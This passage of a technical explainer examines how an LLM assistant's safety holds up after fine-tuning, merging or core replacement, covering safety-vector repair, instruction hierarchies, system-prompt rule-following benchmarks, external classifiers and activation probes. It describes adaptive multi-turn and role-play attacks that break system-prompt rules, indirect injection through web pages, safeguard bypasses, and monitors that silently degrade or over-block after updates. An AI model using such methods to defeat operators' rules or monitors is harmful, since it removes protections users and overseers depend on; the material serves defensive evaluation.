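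Another possible explanation is that refusal can be separated from the rest of the model but broader safety can't. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the direction that triggers refusal from an aligned model's weights into those of its fine-tuned version, but avoiding harm in general draws on much of a model's knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ponkshe and colleagues also measured harm with direct requests that a model should simply refuse. Still, the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a repair tested only on refusals has restored anything else, such as the ability to grade how harmful a message is.

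A repair may not need a distinct subspace. Averaging the model's weights with those of its aligned parent scales back every fine-tuning change equally, yet it removed nearly all of the medical Llama's harmful answers without lowering its task score. Perhaps the last part of the fine-tuning change causes most of the damage to refusals but adds little skill, although nobody has shown this directly.

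*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) provides stronger evidence for repair without a subspace. It found that the safety changes needed in different subject areas were almost at right angles (cosine 0.028), so no single subspace could serve every adapter. SafeLoRA, which projects an adapter's changes onto one safety subspace, lowered the attack success rate only from 54.1% to 53.7%. A trained network that produces a different correction for each adapter lowered it to 10.5% and kept almost all of the adapters' knowledge.

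The evidence suggests that weight arithmetic can restore refusals, sometimes without visible harm to the model's other skills, but no general principle guarantees that those skills will be unaffected. The clinic therefore needs to rerun all its tests after a repair, as it would after a merge.

### When the repair is unavailable

These methods can only relocate alignment that a post-trained model already has, as *Constitutional adapters* (2026) puts it. The clinic therefore needs an aligned model from the same family to copy from.

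A weakly aligned parent isn't much better. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had to replace Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model because SafeLoRA worked poorly with it. The clinic should measure the parent's ASR first, because the repaired model probably won't be much safer than its parent unless the repair includes new safety training, as SafeMERGE's does.

Standard SafeMERGE also needs the unaligned base model, which some developers never publish. RESTA and LSSF avoid this by making their own unaligned copy. Averaging needs only the aligned parent and the fine-tuned model, so it is usually the easiest repair to try first.

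None of the five methods works if the core's architecture changes. A safety vector contains one number for each weight, so it cannot be added to a core with more layers or wider matrices. EnchTable works with several architectures, but each one requires its own surrogate and vector.

Replacing the core with a new version causes a similar problem even when every matrix keeps its shape. If the developer pretrained the new version from scratch, the same position in a matrix no longer has the same function, and adding the old vector would be close to adding noise. The clinic would have to make a new vector from the new core. The training needs little data, since RESTA used only 100 harmful examples and LSSF used 500, but someone has to build a deliberately harmful model and keep it secure.

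Finally, weight arithmetic requires access to the weights. If the clinic rents its model through a company's service, only that company can make the repair. An operator who has access to the model's activations but doesn't want to edit its weights could use a method like the one in *HyperSafe* (2026), which generates a small additional safety network for each fine-tuned model. The method reduced the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1% on fine-tuned models that were not used in its training.

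## Putting safety in the system prompt

An operator who can't edit a model's weights can still write its system prompt. The prompt is plain text stored outside the model, so fine-tuning, merging, stacking or even replacing the core doesn't change its wording. These changes may still stop the prompt from working, because it works only if the new model follows it. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, one model in Tice and colleagues' experiment chose the bad action 9% of the time and another chose it 34% of the time.

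The clinic can confirm in seconds that its rule against diagnosing patients is still in the prompt, but it has to test the model to find out whether the model still follows the rule.

### How models learn to rank instructions

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one stretch of text, with markers between the parts. Model providers train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user, and tool messages. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages come from whoever built the product, and tool messages contain results such as web pages.

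Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B be the set of answers still allowed, and C the set of answers that satisfy the next source's instructions. Starting from the top of the ranking,

new B = B ∩ C if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose the clinic's prompt requires answers in Portuguese. A patient who asks for a short answer gets a short one in Portuguese, which satisfies both instructions. If the patient asks for English, the answer still comes in Portuguese, because no answer can satisfy both. Taken literally, the formula would also discard a harmless request that came in the same message as a conflicting one. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training meant to avoid this by teaching the model to reject only the conflicting part and help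 with the rest.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI use reinforcement learning to train a model to follow the hierarchy. Each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as never to print a certain word, and a short program that checks whether an answer complies. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, writes the user's message. It tries several messages on the model in training and revises them based on which ones work. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program scores each answer. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a wrong answer shows a failure to rank the instructions rather than a lack of skill.

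A model could also score well by refusing everything. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. A model trained without these tasks scored 0.613 for helpfulness on safety-related conversations, compared with 0.773 for one trained with them.

Hierarchy training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers, who could keep revising their messages, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The trained model also got better at following a safety policy in the system prompt, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training makes the prompt a better place for safety rules, but its effects are stored in the weights, where later fine-tuning could weaken them, as with any other post-training.

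### How often models keep an operator's rules

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, is the broadest recent measurement. It tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user's message conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. In some scenarios the user asks the model outright to break the rule, and in others the user tries to get the same result indirectly.

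The models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open-weight models 78.6%, but individual models varied far more. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, while two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, scored 95.6% and 60.4%. If the clinic moved the same prompt from Gemma to Qwen, it could expect the model to break its rules far more often.

How often models follow a rule also depends on the kind of rule. They followed limits on topics and opinions, the kind closest to the clinic's rule against diagnosis, 93.8% of the time. They followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time, so an operator who doesn't want a model to use a tool should disconnect the tool.

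McCauley and colleagues also tested 99 of the scenarios with firmer wording. The table shows how often the models followed the rule when users directly asked for something it prohibited.

| Model | Plain rule | With strengthening clauses, such as one to ignore attempts to override the rule | With a scripted refusal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.5% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
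| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

On average, the strengthening clauses removed about two-thirds of the failures. The results for the scripted refusal are harder to interpret, because a model passed only if it kept the rule and gave the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek may have kept the rule but refused in its own words. Even so, wording that works for one core can do badly with another, so the clinic should retest its prompt wording whenever it replaces the core.

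Models seem to have quickly become better at obeying higher-priority instructions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a test published in 2025 in which GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction in 47.0% of conflicts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on the company's own automated attempts to override system and developer instructions. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the best closed models now resist nearly all direct attempts of this kind. The clinic can't merge or stack those models itself because it doesn't have their weights.

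Models are less reliable when the conflicting instruction comes from a web page or document. In McCauley and colleagues' tests of such cases, the average score was 69.6% for all models and 55.5% for open-weight ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Grok 4.20 scored 61.2%, compared with 92.7% on conflicts with users. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. If the clinic connects its assistant to a search engine, the clinic needs to test these conflicts separately.

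### More rules and longer conversations

Each rule added to the system prompt gives the model another chance to fail. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and the failures are independent, it follows all n rules in a given answer with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98, that probability is 90% for 5 rules, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50.

In practice, rules interfere with one another, so the failures are not independent. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5-mini received eight formatting and style instructions at once. It obeyed the instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, which made four of the others impossible to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises earlier work that tested 20 models on up to 500 simple rules. The strongest models' performance stayed steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined sharply. A clinic that adds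 a few rules a month might therefore see no problems for a long time and then suddenly many.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found an average of 5.1 rules in real system prompts from two public collections. It also tested models on a text adventure game, where every model's performance fell towards zero as the number of if-then rules in the prompt grew, even though no user was trying to break the rules.

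Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models had to follow rules about style and format, such as using no pronouns. An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that point.

| Rules | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini, the best model |
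|---|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule, with two more added later | 63% | 40% |

The last row partly reflects the growing number of rules, since the model had only one to follow at turn 1. The rules also came from the user, and a model with good hierarchy training might keep following rules in a system prompt for longer.

When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level. This suggests that the clinic could restate its rules during long conversations. Guo and colleagues tested something similar by repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message. This helped the original GPT-5-Mini but slightly reduced its general performance, and the tradeoff was worse for the model with hierarchy training.

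Deliberate pressure seems to make models break system prompt rules more often than a few extra turns of conversation do. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 300 policies in the system prompt, written for businesses in 30 industries. Under one policy, a school's assistant must not edit students' essays. The table shows how often the models clearly broke a rule.

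| Model | One prohibited request | Ordinary questions, then a prohibited request | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |

The attacker was another model that planned up to five strategies per rule, each lasting up to seven turns, and one success counted as breaking the rule. Role-play worked especially well. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators on these conversations (a kappa of 0.51), and newer models would probably do better. But all four models would have looked almost perfectly obedient in a test with single messages.

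A model can also break a rule that it can still state. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that two models could still state their constraints when pressured over several turns. Yet the share of conversations in which Gemini Flash-Lite violated those constraints rose from 42.1% after one turn to 78.9% after two, while GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. Asking the clinic's assistant to recite its rules would therefore be a poor test of whether it follows them.

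### Obedience after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model worse at following instructions in general. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 short questions and answers from specialist subjects. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers, but changed by at most 3 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase, one fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence and used capitals. The researchers think the models had picked up the terse style of the training answers.

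*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a smaller drop, of about 8 to 15 points on a standard instruction-following test. Skills that had gained more from post-training lost more in fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Fine-tuning seems to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and pretraining alone does not teach a model to obey a system prompt.

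Neither experiment tested conflicts between an operator and a user, but a model that has become worse at following instructions will probably also be worse at following the operator's. The clinic's medical adapter could weaken instruction following if its training data consisted of short factual answers, even if the model's medical exam scores improved.

### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

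Operators commonly fine-tune a model with the same prompt template they will use afterwards, so that the model works under familiar conditions. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that this could be a mistake when the template includes a safety prompt.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K maths problems with several templates, then tested each resulting model with the different templates. The table covers two templates that differ only in whether they include a safety prompt Meta had recommended for Llama 2. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail.

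| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Llama 2, ASR | Llama 2, maths | GPT-3.5, ASR | GPT-3.5, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.3% | 27.25% | 71.1% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.00% | 6.5% | 0.75% | 69.5% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% | 22.75% | 72.7% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% | 4.50% | 72.4% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% | 36.25% | 71.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% | 27.00% | 73.1% |

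Both fine-tuned models were safest when the safety prompt was left out during fine-tuning and added during use. Including it at both stages made them less safe than leaving it out of both. Switching to a different safety prompt after fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Perhaps the models learned to associate the safety prompt with answering, because every training example that contained it went on to answer the question, but Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not well understood.

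The size of the effect depended on the training data. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned on a general set of instructions, the attack success rate was 21.5% when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use, compared with 2.5% when it was present only during use. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, the rates were 3.75% and 1.50%.

Mixing refusals into the training data also helped, but mainly against requests that resembled those examples. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that began like maths problems and ended by asking for something harmful. With the refusals added, these requests had an attack success rate of 12% when the safety prompt was present during both training and use, and 4% when it was present only during use.

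This experiment is dated, because both models are from 2023 and developers have since done much more to train models to follow system prompts. The clinic can easily repeat the comparison on its own core, and should ask the vendor whether the medical adapter's training data included a safety prompt.

### Obedience after merging or stacking

There is little direct evidence on whether a model still obeys its system prompt after a merge, or with two or more adapters attached. The indirect evidence on merging is discouraging. In Tung and colleagues' merges of five specialist models, instruction following dropped by almost 23 points, more than any other skill.

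Cohere's Command A is a merged model that follows instructions well, scoring 90.9% on a standard test. But after merging it, Cohere trained it further on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer followed every instruction. We therefore can't tell from the final score how much of the ability to follow instructions the merging preserved.

The clinic can measure this directly. It should send the model the same rule-breaking requests with and without the system prompt, and calculate

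effect of the prompt = (share of rules broken without it) − (share broken with it)

Varshney and colleagues' results show why both runs are useful. Without the policy in the prompt, GPT-4o clearly broke 9.6% of the rules and Qwen3 32B broke 19.0%. With it, they broke 0.2% and 1.0%. The two models look about equally safe with the policy in the prompt, but it lowers the violation rate by 9.4 points for GPT-4o and 18 points for Qwen. If a merge left a model with Qwen's habits but made it ignore the prompt, the clinic would see its violation rate rise about twice as much as it would with GPT-4o's habits. The clinic should run this test before and after every recombination, with some of the requests placed late in long conversations.

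### Cohere's safety modes

Cohere divides safety between the weights and the prompt based on who controls the prompt. When it releases a model's weights, anyone can write the prompt or leave it empty, so Cohere trains a core safety behaviour into the model. That behaviour covers violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse. The model may give factual information about these subjects but should not produce content that encourages or enables harm.

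When Cohere runs the model for a business customer, it can add a safety instruction to the prompt, so a newspaper and a children's charity can use the same weights with different safety settings. Cohere's *Safety Modes* describes two settings. In strict mode, the instruction is to reject all content related to violence, hate, misinformation or sex, and to avoid profanity. In contextual mode, the model may discuss these subjects as long as the answer could not lead to harm. If a user asks for a gory account of how people died of the plague, the model declines in strict mode and describes the disease in contextual mode.

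Neither mode permits child sexual abuse material, and Cohere says that customers cannot adjust the model's protections against such core harms. Cohere's own service has no "off" setting for Command A, but Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)* lists one for the version Oracle hosts. With that setting, the model receives no safety instruction, so only the protections in its weights remain. Those protections are weaker for some harms than others. When Cohere tested Command A without a system prompt on requests likely to draw out unsafe content, the model answered safely 89.7% of the time on violence and hate, 87.5% on child sexual abuse and 61.2% on self-harm.

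An operator who relies on these modes should also watch for changes in the service. Cohere's strict-mode instruction for older models required them to refer anyone who asked for medical advice to a professional. The Command A version omits this rule, so a clinic that depended on it would have lost it by upgrading. The service also uses contextual mode whenever a request includes tools or documents, even if the operator has chosen strict mode. The clinic should write any rule it depends on into its own prompt.

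### Which properties suit a prompt

A prompt suits rules that belong to one operator and change often, such as the clinic's emergency number, opening hours and rule against diagnosis. The clinic can change any of them without affecting other users of the same core.

A safety rule should not depend on the prompt if the person who controls the prompt might want to remove the rule. Someone who downloads an open-weight core to get help with a poison will leave out any prompt that forbids it, so the core's developer should train that refusal into the weights or keep the knowledge out of them. The clinic doesn't want to remove such a rule, so it can reasonably repeat it in the prompt as reinforcement. But its patients would depend on the core whenever the prompt failed to load or an attacker persuaded the model to ignore the rule.

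A prompt cannot remove knowledge from a model or give it a skill it lacks. The clinic can use the prompt to describe its scale for grading harmful messages, but a merged model that has lost the ability to grade will still grade badly.

User restrictions depend on both the clinic's login system and the model. The login system can check that someone is a pharmacist and add that fact to the prompt, where patients can't edit it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a separate level for such settings, ranked below the developer's prompt and above the user's message. The model then has to give the verified setting priority over a patient's claim to be a pharmacist. Even models that follow instructions well sometimes fail at this under pressure, so the clinic should keep its most dangerous information out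 of the patients' version of the assistant.

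## Putting safety in external monitors

A rule in the system prompt offers no protection once the core fails to follow it, but an external monitor can still block the answer because it is a separate classifier with its own weights. Fine-tuning, stacking or merging the core does not change those weights. However, some monitors take the core's internal activations as input, and all of these changes can alter the activations.

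### Text monitors and activation probes

A text monitor reads only messages and answers, while an activation probe reads a model's internal state. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes a tradeoff between access to that state and ease of reuse. Text monitors such as Llama Guard are easy to reuse with another model, but each probe depends on how a particular model version represents information. Probes also take less compute to run than text monitors, as do the Disentangled Safety Adapters that serve as guardrails.

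A typical probe calculates one score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations from one layer, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe flags the text if s reaches a threshold T. If the core's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, the probe consists of 4,096 weights, one constant and one threshold.

If the clinic replaces its core, a text monitor still gets sentences in Portuguese, but a probe gets a different h while its w, b and T still fit the old core's h. If the new core's layers have a different width, the probe can't run.

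A system can become less safe even if its text monitor stays the same. Suppose the clinic's monitor catches 90% of harmful answers. If the core complies with 3% of harmful requests, 0.3% of those requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. If two new adapters raise the core's compliance rate to 20%, that share rises to 2%, although the monitor works as well as before. Even this assumes that the monitor catches the new harmful answers as often as the old ones, which the clinic would have to test.

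### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

The AI developer Anthropic relies on external monitors to sell one model with two levels of safety. On June 9, 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model and cost the same, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. New safeguards made the public release possible without weakening the model. Less than three months before the launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

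The main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems. The announcement does not specify whether any of them also read Fable's activations. When a classifier detects a request in a covered area, Fable doesn't answer. The system passes the request to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers cover four areas and run on every request. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing unusual.

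| Area | Requests that may cause a fallback |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive techniques, such as building malware |
| Biology and chemistry | Many questions with both good and harmful uses, such as virology, toxicology and drug design |
| Distillation | Attempts to extract the model's abilities |
| Frontier AI development | A narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips |

Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguard for AI development originally still let Fable answer these requests, but made it less effective in ways users could not see. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and made the safeguard visible after criticism. Hidden interventions are a particular problem for testers, who can't distinguish them from ordinary failures.

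Within cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to separate four categories of request:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

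The second category falls in the grey zone because a hired tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Anthropic blocks such requests on Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

Mythos is for users Anthropic has vetted. At launch, Anthropic's cybersecurity partners could use the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that would give researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. Anthropic can therefore lift restrictions one subject at a time without changing anything inside the model, whereas GRAM does this by switching modules on.

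Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes the two as one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) likewise found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that more permissive safeguards were the only difference between the two. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the cybersecurity programme now also lets security teams apply for advanced cyber capabilities on less powerful models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

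### The cost of false positives

At the June launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the classifiers were right, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over very different users. The first version blocked nearly all biology questions, so a virologist would have had fallbacks all day, while someone drafting business letters might never have had one.

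Many of the false positives were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic believed it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

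Fable and Mythos share their weights, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for version 5.1, released in September. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

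An ordinary over-refusal test could miss this kind of loss. After a fallback, the user usually gets a helpful answer from a weaker model, and a grader looking for refusals would count it as a success. An operator should count fallbacks separately and compare the quality of the answers.

On Anthropic's programming interface, automatic fallback is off until the developer sets it up. Without it, a blocked request returns a technically successful response that includes a reason for stopping. If the clinic built its assistant on this interface and its software ignored that reason, a patient might see an empty reply.

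### Updating a classifier without retraining the core

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice within two months of the launch. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cyber safeguards, and a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models on June 12. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

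The next change went in the other direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier blocks, asked experts to review them, and retrained the classifier on new data created from them. In tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

A clinic would have noticed this immediately. Fable can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause fallbacks, and the fallback model is now Claude Opus 5. A parent's question about a dangerous dose of paracetamol is close enough to toxicology that the clinic would have to test whether it causes a fallback.

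Neither change required retraining Fable itself, whereas correcting a pretraining filter would have. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding tool should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives with Fable 5.1. That reduction reflects both a new version of the model and improved safeguards, so it is less clear how much the classifiers contributed.

Monitors are easy to update, but an update can make a customer's measurements out of date. An over-refusal rate that a clinic measured in June would have been outdated by August, although the model's weights had not changed. Changing a monitor therefore calls for the same tests as changing the core.

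### Weights that leave the company's servers

Fable's classifiers protect the model only while requests pass through them. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere without the classifiers and without passing the checks for Mythos. Anthropic says its classifiers work alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Of these layers, only the safety training is stored in the weights, and further fine-tuning can weaken it.

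Copying a model's abilities has a similar effect. Anthropic blocks distillation because competitors could train their own models on Fable's answers and release the resulting capabilities without appropriate safeguards.

The weights of an open-weight core are outside the developer's servers from the start. The monitor the clinic rents can protect the clinic's patients, but it can't stop someone else from downloading the core and running it without a monitor. This limit applies to both text monitors and probes.

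### Which updates make a probe stale

Duan's June 2026 benchmark tested whether probes keep working when an operator changes the core. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each core, Duan trained probes on four tasks at six depths, froze them, and applied them to twelve kinds of updated model. This gave 2,520 results, after excluding combinations for which no suitable model was available.

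Duan scored the probes by AUC, the same ranking score that Krishna and colleagues used for their adapters. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and treated a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as no longer usable.

| Update to the core | Median change in AUC | Big drops | No longer usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
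| LoRA adapter, merged into the core | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantized core | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization, which stores a model in less precise numbers so that it costs less to run, hardly affected the probes, but adapters often did. Nearly the same probes failed whether an adapter was merged into the core or kept separate. This is expected, since both versions compute W + BA, the core's weights plus the adapter's update.

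The probe's task mattered as much as the update. Probes that detect personal information had big drops in 57.1% of cases, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests and 21.0% for high-stakes situations. The most stable probes, which distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them, had big drops in only 7.9% of cases. These averages include the quantized models, so the rates after fine-tuning alone would be higher.

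The updated models still contained the information that the probes needed. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered most of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had moved the signal to a somewhat different direction, so the old weights w were no longer aligned with it.

This makes a cheap repair possible. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new cores and fits a matrix A that converts the new activations back into approximately the old ones. The original probe then calculates

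s = w · (A h_new) + b

Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 had become stale and needed repair. All 111 repairs succeeded, either recovering at least half of the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70. The method needs no newly labeled examples, but the operator has to keep the old core, or its saved activations, after an update to fit A.

### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

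A larger change to the core does not necessarily do more damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (October 2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

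Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, had rotated. It had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of 2,474 prompts.

If only the rotation mattered, a probe would keep a share of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 for 35°. On that basis, the probes in the distilled models should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the movement was into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, so that part barely affected how well the old boundary separated them. An engineer who measured only the angle might discard a probe that still worked.

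The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, which matters to the clinic whether or not it updates its core. Tsatsos compared the probes with a simple classifier that sees only the text of the prompt. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on the main test set, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person. On the separate set, the advantage was sometimes as small as 0.03. The probes therefore respond partly to alarming words, so they could wrongly flag a patient's question about overdoses.

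It isn't clear why ranking held up so well here when adapters damaged so many of Duan's probes. The tasks differed, since Tsatsos did not test probes for personal information. Duan's probes also read the activations at only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight, and an average may be less sensitive to small changes. Neither study tested this explanation. The clinic can't assume that its probe will keep working just because the update is a common one.

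### A frozen threshold after an update

AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but an operator has to choose a threshold to turn the ranking into decisions. To test what happens to those decisions when the core is updated, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the core without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests, covering 16 updates between publicly available models, two of which they also tested with a second dataset.

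The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no probe was stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows a few of the results.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
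| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | × 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row is the worst case. Its factor is 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim calculated the ratio for each of 1,000 random divisions of the prompts and averaged the results.

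On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% increases daily false alarms from 10,100 to 151,200. If staff spent one minute on each, the extra 141,100 would take about 2,350 hours a day.

The probe also caught more harmful prompts after that update. If the same service received 1,000 harmful prompts a day, the probe would flag 396 of them before the update and 791 after it, but there would be about 357 more false alarms for each additional catch. About one flag in 27 would be correct before the update, compared with about one in 192 afterwards. At that rate, staff who review the flags may well stop taking them seriously.

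The last row of the table shows a more dangerous change. After Mistral updated its instruct model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe flagged about one-eighteenth as many harmless prompts as before, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones. To the clinic, this would look like an improvement, because complaints about blocked questions would almost stop.

Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of nine tests, which mostly replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The second group mostly updated models that had already been through some post-training, and only two of its nine tests had a large rise. Shire and Kim warn against attributing this difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also used different data and input formats. But another study they cite also found that thresholds move less when the starting model is already post-trained,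 which is the more common situation for an operator installing a new version of the same assistant.

### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order and the AUC stay the same, but more prompts reach the threshold because it hasn't moved.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then adds 1.3 to the score of every prompt, harmless or harmful. The threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, so it flags about 15% of harmless prompts. A uniform shift of this size can produce a rise like the worst one Shire and Kim measured.

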